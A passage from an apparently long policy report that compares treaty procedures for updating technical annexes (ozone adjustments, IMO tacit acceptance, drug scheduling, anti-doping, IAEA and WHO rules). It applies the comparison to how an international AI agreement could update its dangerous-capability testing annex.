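| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months (June 1994) | 178 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months (November 1999) | 157 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | At least 25 months (2002) | 132 |

Adjustments became binding 9 to 17 months or more before amendments did, even though the amendments had a low ratification threshold. The Copenhagen Amendment, reproduced in *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1992), needed only twenty ratifications. It was to take effect on 1 January 1994 if it had them by then, and otherwise 90 days after the twentieth. It took effect more than five months after that date, and the Montreal Amendment, with the same threshold, took effect about ten months after its own target date.

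Those dates also make the amendments look faster than they were, because the amendments took effect then only for countries that had already ratified. Any other party joins 90 days after it deposits its own ratification, which may be years later. In September 2007, almost eight years after the Beijing meeting, 59 parties still had not joined the amendment adopted there.

The Kigali Amendment of 15 October 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. It took effect more than 26 months later, on 1 January 2019. According to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016), the twentieth ratification arrived on 17 November 2017, and the parties had written the remaining 410-day wait into the text. Ratification was therefore not the obstacle this time.

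Coverage was the greater weakness, since China, India and the United States were not among the 64 states that, along with the European Union, had ratified the amendment by the day it took effect. India ratified it in 2021, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Iran had still not finished ratifying it when the parties met in November 2026, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026). If a testing annex were amended in this way, some parties could remain bound by the old version for years while others were bound by the new one.

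### Substances that are not on the list

The parties can adjust controls only on substances that the protocol already lists. To add a substance, Article 2(10) requires them to use the amendment procedure of the parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The parties could use the faster adjustment procedure for HCFCs in 2007 because the Copenhagen Amendment had already listed them. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007), a notice to American companies, stated that HCFCs were already under control and that the adjustments would only speed up the controls.

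Adding new substances has been much harder. The island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs in 2009, and the Kigali Amendment, which did so, had a latency of more than nine years counted from that first proposal. Much of the delay came from a political dispute over chemicals that do not harm the ozone layer, which a faster procedure would not have settled. At the 2007 meeting, the European Union raised the unlisted solvent n-propyl bromide and other short-lived ozone-depleting substances. The United States replied that they posed no significant threat, and the EU dropped its proposals by the end of the week. In July 2026 a proposal to add nitrous oxide failed for lack of consensus, according to the trade publication Refindustry (2026).

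A testing annex with the same limit would let the parties adjust the token budget, number of attempts or threshold score. They could not add a new dangerous capability, such as large-scale manipulation of public opinion, to an agreement that covered only hacking and biological weapons. This restriction is easy to defend because a new capability extends what governments have agreed to limit, and their parliaments may reasonably want a say.

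Elicitation methods are harder to update by adjustment. If the annex contained a closed list of permitted scaffolds, a new scaffold would be treated like a new substance, and adding it would need ratification. In the invented example of Model A, the parties could raise the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens by adjustment, which would raise the official score from 38 to 46. They would have to ratify the addition of the better scaffold, which lifts the score to 57, above the limit of 50. Adjustment alone would correct 8 of the 19 missing points and leave a dangerous model on sale.

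The ozone parties divided the work between amendment and adjustment. The Copenhagen Amendment listed HCFCs and methyl bromide but left most of the developing countries' schedules for them blank, and it instructed the parties to fill in those schedules by 1 January 1996 through adjustments under Article 2(9). The parties did so in Vienna 25 days before the deadline. An AI agreement could likewise have governments ratify the list of capabilities and a broad definition of elicitation that covers any scaffold, budget or post-training method. The parties could then add each new method to the test by adjustment.

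An adjustment would not bind a country that had never ratified the underlying text. In September 2007, 13 parties had not joined the Copenhagen Amendment, so they presumably had no HCFC limits for the new decision to tighten. An AI agreement would avoid such gaps if every member had to accept the full list of capabilities and the definition of elicitation when it joined.

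## Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, has used tacit acceptance to update its technical rules since the early 1970s. The procedure is dependable, but a change normally takes at least 22 to 24 months to go from proposal to binding rule, about twice as long as an uncontested change under the CWC. Opponents can also hold up a change before the deadlines for acceptance begin to run, as happened in a dispute over a climate measure that was still open in December 2026.

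### Amendments that never took effect

Governments eventually included all six failed amendments to the 1960 SOLAS Convention in a new convention, written in 1974. It came into force on 25 May 1980, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended*, an entry in an online library of maritime law. Safety rules from 1966 therefore took more than 13 years to come into force.

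Under the old two-thirds rule, the number of acceptances needed for an amendment rose as more states joined a convention. IMO notes that amending a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. For example, the air pollution rules in Annex VI of MARPOL, IMO's convention on pollution from ships, needed fifteen states to take effect, according to i-law's *Protocol of 1997 to Amend the International Convention*. The marine fuel news service ENGINE reports that the annex now has 108 parties, so under the old rule 72 of them would have to accept an amendment.

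Amendments to the 1954 convention on oil pollution also needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and took effect twelve months after that. The 1971 amendments on the tanks of oil tankers never took effect, according to i-law.

### The steps of Article VIII

Article VIII of the 1974 SOLAS Convention sets out the current procedure for most of the technical annex:

1. A government submits a text to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it to all IMO members and all parties at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
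2. The committee considers the text. Parties that do not belong to IMO may take part.
3. The parties adopt the text by two thirds of those present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be present.
4. The Secretary-General sends the adopted text to the parties.
5. After two years, or another period of at least one year that two thirds of those voting chose at adoption, the parties count as having accepted the text, unless objections have reached one of the two blocking thresholds (more than a third of the parties, or half of the world's tonnage).
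6. Six months later the change binds every party that has not objected.

The committee usually gives a draft non-binding approval at one session, has it circulated, and adopts it at a later one.

A party that cannot meet the date may also exempt itself for up to a year. According to i-law, one set of changes took effect for Egypt on 1 October 1995, a year later than for others, and Panama was exempt from a single regulation for a year. The United Kingdom objected to a set of changes in December 1993.

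If a state objects to an amendment, other parties may refuse to recognize the certificates it issues to its ships on that matter, although they must recognize those of a state with a temporary exemption. An AI agreement could copy this rule. A government could reject a new testing annex, but other countries would no longer have to accept its test results, so companies like the maker of Model A would gain less by choosing the most lenient country.

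Unless it provides otherwise, a SOLAS amendment on ship structure applies only to ships whose construction starts on or after the day the amendment takes effect. The same default would fit AI badly, because a stricter testing annex would not apply to models already on sale.

### How MARPOL differs

Article 16 of MARPOL, reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973*, follows the same pattern, with a minimum acceptance period of ten months. It also gives governments two more ways to slow a change. A party may declare that a change to an annex will not bind it without its express approval, and the article sets no deadline for that approval. When the committee adopts a change, it can also require express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage. IMO had tried to stop relying on this rule, which became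 important in 2025.

The shortest normal latencies follow from the fixed periods, leaving out the time needed to send the adopted text to the parties:

| Procedure | Circulation before the decision | Acceptance period | Final wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, standard period | 6 months | 24 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| SOLAS, shortest period | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 24 months |
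| MARPOL, shortest period | 6 months | 10 months | 6 months | 22 months |

The IMO's figure of 18 to 24 months almost certainly starts at adoption, because SOLAS requires at least 18 months from adoption. It becomes 24 to 30 months when measured from the proposal. Even the MARPOL minimum is longer than the 14 to 16 months that ozone adjustments usually take.

A routine change can take close to the minimum time. The amendments in University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, which concern MARPOL's rules on garbage, drew no reported objections. They counted as accepted on 1 February 2005 and took effect on 1 August. Since the acceptance period is at least ten months, the committee must have adopted them by 1 April 2004. Under the circulation rule, the proposal must date from October 2003 or earlier.

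### The four-year cycle

Most SOLAS changes take longer than the minimum because the Maritime Safety Committee prefers them to take effect together. It first agreed on a four-year cycle in 1991, let the practice lapse and reinstated it in May 2014. IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) set 1 January 2020 as the first common date and 1 January 2024 as the next. An amendment adopted less than 18 months before one common date should take effect on the following one.

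Four sets of amendments in i-law's list took effect on the first common date. The last column adds the six months of circulation to give the minimum latency.

| Adoption | Binding effect | Time from adoption | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 1 January 2020 | About 43 months | At least 49 months |
| November 2016 | 1 January 2020 | About 37 months | At least 43 months |
| June 2017 | 1 January 2020 | About 30 months | At least 36 months |
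| May 2018 | 1 January 2020 | About 19 months | At least 25 months |

The 2016 changes took twice as long as those of May 2018 only because the committee adopted them earlier in the cycle. In general, the wait after adoption is between 18 months and

$$18 + 48 = 66 \text{ months}.$$

If adoptions are spread evenly over the cycle, amendments take effect an average of 42 months after adoption, or 48 months after the proposal. In June 2019, for example, the committee adopted a footnote to some forms for recording a ship's equipment. It took effect on 1 January 2024, about four and a half years later.

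The guidance gives no reason for the cycle, but it is probably meant to spare the industry constant small changes. Shipyards and equipment makers can prepare for several new rules at once, and owners who order a ship know which rules will apply to it. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), written for an association of shipowners, calls a well-defined starting date crucial to certainty in the industry. AI developers would also value fixed dates, but putting a testing annex on a four-year cycle would add years to its protocol age.

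The guidance allows faster changes in two exceptional circumstances. One is a serious accident or near miss, if similar incidents are likely to affect much of the world fleet and the existing rules are inadequate or missing. The other is a change in another body's rules that cannot wait for the next date. The committee has also since departed from the cycle. IMO's list of recent amendments includes SOLAS changes that took effect on 1 July 2024 and 1 January 2026.

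Some technical codes, including the one on dangerous goods, are updated on their own cycles. IMO invited governments to apply one update to that code voluntarily from 1 January 2023, a year before it became binding. An AI agreement could likewise invite voluntary early use of a new testing annex, so that willing laboratories would use the better test while the parties could still object.

### Urgent changes after disasters

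The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised fears that terrorists might use a ship as a weapon. That November, IMO's Assembly agreed to hold a special conference on new security rules. In December 2002 the conference adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which requires ships and ports to assess threats, appoint security officers and keep security plans. Related changes to SOLAS made the code mandatory from 1 July 2004, 1,024 days after the attacks.

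Two ferry disasters led to changes on a similar timescale:

| Event | Adoption | Binding effect | Time from adoption | Time from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsizes, March 1987 | April 1988 | 22 October 1989 | 18 months | 31 months |
| *Estonia* sinks, September 1994 | November 1995 | 1 July 1997 | 19 months | 33 months |
| Attacks on the United States, September 2001 | December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | 19 months | 34 months |

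Each time, governments took a little over a year to agree on a text, and the treaty's minimum periods made up most of the remaining delay. By comparison, the Novichok listing took 27 months from the Salisbury attack, even though Russia objected.

Amending the treaty through a conference may be faster. A third of the parties must support calling one, but Article VIII does not require its proposals to be circulated for six months beforehand. The normal acceptance periods also apply only "unless the Conference decides otherwise", which seems to permit shorter ones. The governments that met in 2002 still allowed more than 18 months before their amendments took effect, probably because thousands of ships and ports had to prepare. Laboratories could switch to a new test much sooner, so an AI agreement could set a far shorter minimum period for urgent changes.

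### The work before a proposal

These figures leave out most of the negotiation. In IMO's steps for amending MARPOL, submission and drafting come before approval and circulation, so members settle many disputes before the text is circulated. Under the CWC, by contrast, the three governments made their Novichok proposal first and negotiated with Russia afterwards. A comparison that starts at circulation therefore makes IMO look faster than it is.

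The early work can take many years. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* traces IMO's work on carbon dioxide from ships back to a 1997 resolution. IMO adopted binding design standards for energy efficiency in 2011, a first strategy on greenhouse gases in 2018 and a stricter one in 2023. *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, by the Norwegian law firm Thommessen, describes the resulting proposal as the product of close to a decade of negotiation.

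A new scaffold should need less preparation than a worldwide charge on emissions. But experts would still have to show that the scaffold raises scores reliably, and governments would have to agree on what to do with the result. An AI agreement could save time by having a technical group draft new annexes continuously instead of waiting for a government to ask for one.

### The Net-Zero Framework

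The Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy in ships' fuel and tighten the limit over time. Ships above the limit would pay a charge, and the money would support cleaner fuels and countries vulnerable to climate change. The rules would apply to ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The Maritime Executive puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

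IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft in April 2025 as a new chapter of MARPOL Annex VI. IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO's climate deal sets course* reports 63 votes in favour, 16 against and 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend. The committee planned to adopt the chapter at a special session in October. The chapter could then have taken effect around March 2027, about 23 months after approval.

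Before that session, the US secretaries of state and transportation warned governments that supporting the framework could bring sanctions, tariffs, port fees or visa restrictions. The session opened on 14 October. Before the expected vote on adoption, the United States asked the committee to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, Lloyd's List reported. On 16 October the chair suspended the talks for a consultation the US delegation had requested, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. The next day Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year.

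The motion to postpone passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), from the engine industry association CIMAC, records that China and India voted in favour. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework in April, abstained. The committee never voted on the framework or on the acceptance procedure.

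### Tacit or explicit acceptance

With 108 parties to Annex VI, the two procedures would work as follows:

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the change into force | A set period without enough objections | Acceptance by 72 parties with at least half of the world's tonnage |
| What stops it | Objections from 36 parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's tonnage | Too few acceptances |
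| Earliest binding effect | 16 months after adoption | 6 months after the last acceptance needed |
| Parties bound | All except those that opt out | Only those that accept |

Under tacit acceptance, 36 governments would have to act to stop the framework, whereas explicit acceptance would require 72 to act to bring it into force. A government that feared American sanctions could help defeat the framework under explicit acceptance by doing nothing.

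Supporters of tacit acceptance pointed out that IMO had used it for some fifty years. Brazil's negotiator said that explicit acceptance "simply does not work", because national procedures are complicated and shipping needs predictable rules. An opinion piece in Lloyd's List warned that switching to explicit acceptance would set a dangerous precedent for other policies. BIMCO pointed out that the drafters had assumed tacit acceptance when they wrote fixed dates into the text, so under the slower procedure the start dates for some duties might pass before the rules became binding.

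Opponents replied that the framework was not an ordinary technical change. During the drafting, several states had argued that a charge and a fund went beyond the scope of MARPOL. IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could choose to use the convention this way, but their advice did not settle whether silence was enough to bind a state to a new financial system. In February 2026, US official Marco Sylvester warned that decisions without explicit acceptance threatened IMO's future, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026).

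Both sides had a reasonable case. MARPOL requires changes to an annex to relate to the substance of that annex, and new annexes need express acceptance. Rules on fuel clearly belong in an annex on air pollution, but it is less clear that a fund worth billions of dollars a year does. The American proposal was also a convenient way to weaken a measure that the United States opposed under any procedure.

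### From adjournment to a second delay

The committee discussed the framework again from 27 April to 1 May 2026. In March, the United States had asked it to end work on the framework, arguing that the rules would promote expensive and unavailable fuels and disrupt trade. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) also reports that a group of oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, wanted realistic timetables, no punitive measures and a decision by consensus. European and Pacific island governments wanted to keep the charge, partly to fund help for the countries most at risk.

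Researchers at University College London counted 59 countries in favour of keeping the framework as the basis for further work and 51 in favour of reopening it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. The committee kept the text but allowed new proposals. A working group met in September, when observers thought at least two thirds of states supported a central system of charges and rewards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). The group met again in November but did not settle the main differences.

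Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026) cites informal reports that the US delegation was open that month to a possible start in 2029, provided there was no carbon tax and no fund run by IMO.

The committee had set aside 4 December to resume the special session, but it extended its ordinary meeting to that day instead and postponed the decision again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) states that most countries backed the core design, including the fund, but a handful blocked progress. The next date for adoption is October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, and an alternative text would first need approval in April.

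If the committee adopts a text in October 2027 under tacit acceptance, the rules could bind states from about February 2029. That would be 46 months after the original approval, twice as long as planned.

### Contested changes to an annex

The delay occurred because MARPOL sets no deadline for adopting amendments. After an objection, the CWC requires a decision at the next session. MARPOL has no such requirement, so opponents could delay adoption by a year with a procedural motion.

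Those seeking to adjourn also needed fewer votes than the framework's supporters, because a simple majority was enough to adjourn, while adoption requires two thirds of the Annex VI parties that vote for or against. Annex VI has only 108 parties, so the 127 delegations that voted or abstained on the adjournment must have included some from outside it. An AI agreement could require the same two-thirds majority to postpone a vote as to adopt a change, and let only the parties bound by the annex take part.

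Forcing a vote on adoption might not have saved the framework. It won 63 votes in April 2025, 80% of those cast for or against, but only 49 countries, or 46%, voted against adjournment. Some governments that wanted more time might have supported adoption in a final vote, though a defeat would have been harder to reverse than a postponement. After adoption, tacit acceptance would have counted silence as consent, but objections from a third of the parties would still have blocked the framework. Thirty-six of the 51 countries that wanted to reopen the text would have been enough, if they were parties to the annex.

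The tonnage threshold gives countries with large fleets extra power. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that the US State Department counted Liberia and Panama, which have two of the world's largest ship registers, among the partners that backed work on competing proposals. If an AI agreement weighted objections by computing power in the same way, one or two countries might be able to block every update, and they could be the ones whose models the test was meant to restrain.

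The adjournment also stopped three uncontested changes that the committee had put in the same package as the framework, including stricter pollution limits for ships in the North-East Atlantic. The committee then separated out the Atlantic limits and adopted them in spring 2026. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that they will take effect on 1 September 2027. Ships must comply a year later. Adoption came about six months late, which brought the time from approval to binding effect to 29 months. A new token budget for a testing annex could be delayed in the same way if drafters put it in a package with a disputed limit.

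Most updates to a testing annex would be smaller than the Net-Zero Framework and would raise no money, but an update that outlawed a leading company's product could provoke similar resistance. MARPOL lets the committee choose between tacit and explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. By then everyone knows who will gain from each procedure, so the choice is open to dispute. This is another reason for an AI agreement to fix the procedure in the treaty itself, as the CWC does for its Annex on Chemicals.

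## Faster procedures for drugs, doping, nuclear safeguards and health

Some treaties allow faster updates to their technical lists than the shipping, ozone or chemical weapons conventions do. An update can take about three months under UNESCO's anti-doping convention and about half a year under the 1961 drug convention, whereas a normal ozone adjustment takes at least a year. But a quick procedure doesn't guarantee quick changes. In 1997 governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a quick way to update its reporting lists, but 26 years later they had never used it. The World Health Organization (WHO) shortened the waiting periods in its health regulations in 2022, yet the next changes still took almost three years.

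### Drug scheduling

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers many other drugs, such as LSD and amphetamines. Both sort substances into schedules with different levels of control, and the steps for changing a schedule are nearly the same:

1. A party or WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General that a substance may belong in a schedule, or in a different one.
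2. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the evidence, and WHO makes a recommendation.
3. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 elected member states, decides. The 1961 convention requires a simple majority of those voting, and the 1971 convention two thirds of the whole commission.
4. The Secretary-General sends the decision to governments. Under Article 3 of the 1961 convention, it takes effect for each party on the day the notice arrives. Under Article 2(7) of the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, it takes full effect 180 days after the date of the notice.

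WHO can therefore start a change itself, whereas the CWC leaves that to governments.

A party that dislikes a decision can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it. The deadline is 90 days under one convention and 180 under the other, according to *Scheduling procedures*, a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The decision stays in effect during the review. The 1971 convention also lets a party declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying some of the controls on a newly listed drug, though it must still apply a minimum set.

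The most recent round shows how much the effective date matters. WHO recommended controls on three substances on 27 November 2025, according to a European Commission proposal on how EU members should vote. The commission scheduled its decisions for 10 March 2026, as a transcript from the United Nations (2026) records. It placed two nitazenes, which are very strong synthetic opioids, under the 1961 convention and one synthetic cannabinoid under the 1971 convention, as announced in UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026). If the Secretary-General takes $n$ days to send the notice, the latencies are

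$$103 + n \text{ days for the nitazenes and } 103 + n + 180 = 283 + n \text{ days for the cannabinoid}.$$

The same office has taken 54 to 117 days for ozone adjustments. A similar delay here would mean 157 to 220 days for the nitazenes and 337 to 400 days for the cannabinoid. The same commission took both decisions at the same session, so the six-month difference comes entirely from one clause in the 1971 convention.

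The rest of the speed comes largely from regular meetings. WHO's committee has lately met every October and the commission meets every March, so a drug that misses one round can go into the next. In March 2025 the commission placed six substances under control. UNODC's *CND 68 concludes* links four of them, all opioids, to fatal overdoses. WHO's *Forty-ninth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2026) shows that the committee had a list of substances, draft reviews and a questionnaire for governments ready before its next meeting, in October 2026.

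The commission also decides on one substance at a time. According to CND Blog's *Plenary — Wednesday morning session* (2025), the chair asked members whether they wished to add a specific opioid to a specific schedule, then moved on to the next. Governments therefore cannot easily withhold agreement on one drug to gain something on another.

### Coca and cannabis

The procedure is much slower when the substance matters to powerful groups or whole countries. Bolivia asked WHO in June 2023 to review the coca leaf, which is in the same schedule as cocaine. In December 2025, 30 months later, WHO recommended no change. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) criticises the outcome, noting that outside academics had spent a year on the literature without finding clinically meaningful harm to public health, and that none of the WHO committee's 14 experts came from the Andean region.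 The committee kept the leaf in Schedule I because people can easily extract cocaine from it. Jelsma replies that other treaty articles would still restrict coca growing for the cocaine trade.

The committee took up coca and the nitazenes at the same meeting in October 2025. Formally, it had to decide only which schedule each substance belonged in. But the coca decision had consequences for Indigenous rights, farmers and the fight against cocaine, and the nitazene decision faced no comparable opposition.

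Cannabis is the better example of a contested vote. WHO recommended several changes in January 2019, and the commission postponed its decision twice. On 2 December 2020 it voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to accept one of them, which removed cannabis from the most restrictive schedule of the 1961 convention. The simple-majority rule let a divided commission reach a decision, but only 22 months after the recommendations.

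### The anti-doping list

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the sports movement run together, publishes a list of the substances and methods it bans in sport. UNESCO's *Internationaal Verdrag tegen doping in de sport* (2005) commits governments to fighting doping and includes the list as Annex I. WADA's changes to the list enter the annex automatically unless the parties object, according to DRZE's *International Convention against Doping in Sport*.

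Article 34 sets the periods. After WADA reports a change, UNESCO's Director-General notifies the parties, who have 45 days to object. The change counts as approved unless two thirds of them do. The Director-General then sends a second notice, and 45 days later the change binds every party that has not refused it. The minimum is

$$45 + 45 = 90 \text{ days},$$

plus the time needed to send the notices. DRZE puts the number of states at more than 170, so at least 114 governments would have to object to stop a new list. Under SOLAS a little over a third of the parties can do that.

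These periods fit WADA's calendar. Its code requires a new list at least once a year and allows three months after publication before it takes effect. If WADA publishes a list on 1 October and UNESCO sends its notices immediately, both periods end on 30 December, two days before the list applies in sport. Global Affairs Canada's *Narcotics (UNESCO)* (2023), an entry in the Canadian government's catalogue, covers one such round of changes, to both the list and the standards for medical exemptions.

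WADA can move this fast because it settles most disputes before the treaty procedure begins. It circulates a draft for comment earlier in the year, and its experts review the replies. The 90 days do not include this earlier work, much as IMO's figures exclude the drafting before circulation.

WADA takes longer when a ban would disrupt ordinary medical care. In September 2022 it decided to ban the painkiller tramadol in competition from 1 January 2024, a year later than the objection procedure would have allowed, to give athletes and doctors more time to prepare.

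A government that refuses a new list remains bound by the old one, which could leave states with different rules, as can happen at IMO. This matters less in sport because federations apply WADA's list to their athletes whatever a government has accepted, so a government that refuses the list gains little for its own competitors.

### The Additional Protocol's unused clause

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Under an agreement called an additional protocol, a government gives the agency more information about its nuclear industry and more access to its sites. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997. Governments must report the 15 activities listed in Annex I, such as assembling gas centrifuges for uranium enrichment, and exports of the equipment listed in Annex II.

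Article 16.b lets the Board amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts open to any member state. The amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. States don't have to ratify it, and the article gives them no right to opt out. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) explains that the drafters wanted every protocol to change at the same time so that reporting duties would not diverge.

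The procedure for updating the annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol would suit an AI testing annex very well, but there is no dated case that shows how long it takes. Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, found that nobody had formally proposed a change in 26 years. The IAEA's web page for its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1998) lists no revisions except corrections from 1998.

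The technology covered by Annex II did change. The annex came from the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries that had revised its guidelines 14 times by 2019. Sevini and colleagues count ten items added to the Trigger List since 1997, four of them in 1997 itself, so the annex was out of date within months of its approval. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) describes a study of 38 technologies missing from the annexes. It also notes that the entry on coolant pumps cites an American engineering standard that has since changed, so a government might fail to report a pump that meets the newer standard.

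The negotiators disagreed about tritium, a material used in some nuclear weapons, and dropped it from Annex I. Their chairman proposed adopting only the items that everyone accepted because the Board could add the others later through the simplified procedure, but the Board has added none of them.

Governments have seriously considered an update only once. In 2006 the IAEA's staff suggested a review to a committee on strengthening inspections, but the committee could not agree on any recommendations. Sevini and colleagues, whose panel included Mayhew, blame the failure on attempting technical work in a highly political setting. They also report that the staff and the member states each prefer the other to act first, and that some governments may fear having to change their own laws.

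Disuse makes the problem worse. Goodman and Stern, of the US State Department and Brookhaven National Laboratory, observe that people now see the "simplified" process as a significant hurdle. Mayhew recommends regular reviews, partly because invoking a clause after decades of disuse could itself look like a political act. If governments reviewed the annexes every year, a proposal to add a type of valve would attract little attention.

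### The International Health Regulations

WHO's International Health Regulations set binding rules on how governments report and respond to outbreaks. Amendments are adopted by the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, and bind every party that does not reject them in time. Proposals must reach the parties at least four months before the assembly that considers them.

Before 2022, parties had 18 months from notification to reject an amendment, which took effect after 24 months. In May 2022 the assembly cut these periods to 10 and 12 months. The old periods applied to this change too, so it took effect only on 31 May 2024. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected it and kept the longer periods. An AI agreement should therefore start with short periods, because shortening them later would require the slow procedure and might not bind everyone.

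Governments had until 30 September 2022 to propose a much larger set of amendments, and they proposed more than 300. They argued over access to medicines, technology transfer, money and how to monitor compliance. The assembly adopted a much shorter package by consensus on 1 June 2024. WHO then took 110 days to send the official notice, mainly because it had to align the text in six languages. The package took effect on 19 September 2025, 1,085 days after the deadline for proposals.

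Negotiation accounts for 610 of those days. The shorter periods saved a year, but they could not affect the time governments needed to agree.

The UK's health department used the ten months to review what the amendments meant for domestic law, according to UK Parliament records. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Italy and Israel also announced rejections that month. The rejections did not stop the amendments, but because of them, outbreak rules now differ between countries.

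### Separating the causes of speed

The next table compares the four cases. For drugs, the period in the last row starts at WHO's recommendation. For doping it starts at WADA's notice, and for the health regulations at the deadline for proposals.

| | Drugs | Doping | Additional Protocol annexes | Health regulations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standing expert review | Yes | Yes | No | No |
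| Fixed yearly date | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the annual assembly |
| How states decide | Majority vote | Silence | Consensus by custom | Consensus, though a vote was possible |
| Wait after notice or adoption | None or 180 days | 45 days | Four months | 12 months |
| Cost of compliance | Low for most new drugs | Low for most changes | Mostly extra reporting | Varied, sometimes high |
| Latency | About 5 to 7 months, or 11 to 13 under the 1971 convention | About 3 months | Never used | 36 months |

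The Additional Protocol helps to separate the causes. It covers a narrow question, with a short wait and a fairly low burden, but it has never been updated. It most clearly lacks a standing review and a fixed date, so those are probably what gets an update started. Four cases are weak evidence, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group supports this explanation, since it meets every year, decides by consensus and has repeatedly revised much the same list. However, its members are all exporters with similar interests, which also makes agreement easier.

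Majority voting seems to matter more for finishing a change than for starting one. Most new opioids would probably get through the drug commission without a vote, but cannabis would not have, and the experience of the IAEA committee suggests what would have happened under consensus. The commission has agreed less readily since then. Global Commission on Drug Policy's *Global Commission Engages at CND69 Amid Evolving Dynamics in International Drug Policy* (2026) reports that every resolution at the March 2026 session needed a vote. The drug commission still controlled its three substances that week.

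The periods after a decision are the simplest part to measure because a clause sets their length, for example at 180 days. Governments accept a short period more readily when they have little to do during it. A ban on a nitazene with no medical use disrupts almost nobody, but new rules on pandemics may require laws, budgets and staff, which is why the health regulations still allow ten months for objections.

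### Which features a contested AI annex could have

Drafters can write a standing review and a yearly date into an AI agreement, and few governments would have a strong reason to refuse. A standing panel would have to propose a testing annex every autumn, even if it found no need for changes, so that updates would be routine. The choice of experts would cause disputes, as it did over coca, especially because many people who understand elicitation work for the companies being tested.

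A yearly date also has a drawback, because a scaffold published just after the panel closes its review has to wait about twelve months for the next one. Two rounds a year would halve that wait.

Short periods are also realistic, because laboratories can switch tests quickly and national laws can refer to the annex as amended. The 45 days that anti-doping officials get should be enough for a change in the testing method, though governments would want longer for a change in the limit.

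Majority voting is harder to obtain because the United States and China would each have to accept that other countries could outvote them on a test for their own companies' models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead gives both of them a veto. Without some form of majority decision, a contested update could end up like the IAEA annexes. Drafters could delegate the test manual to a technical body, but both governments would probably want to control that body.

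Drafters have little control over the last two features. Running a new test takes a company only some staff time and computing power, but failing it could do the company far more harm. A proposal to adopt the scaffold that takes Model A over the limit would look as narrow as a proposal to list one opioid, but the government of the model's maker would treat it more as Bolivia treated coca.

An AI agreement modelled on the 1961 drug convention could therefore update its test in about half a year if the change was largely uncontroversial, and in less than four months if the notice also went out promptly. A contested update would take far longer. The cannabis decision took 678 days from recommendation to vote, longer than the whole Novichok procedure, and postponements accounted for much of that time.

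The anti-doping convention avoids such waits because a new list takes effect unless two thirds of the parties object. A government therefore gains nothing by delaying its decision, and can block the list only by persuading enough others to object. States accept this partly because sports bodies will apply the list anyway. An equivalent annex for AI would contain methods that leading laboratories already use in their own tests. Governments might then let it take effect without objecting, although a company whose next model was about to fail those tests would still have a strong reason to ask its government to oppose it.

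## Gains from scaffolds and run-time budgets on an unchanged model

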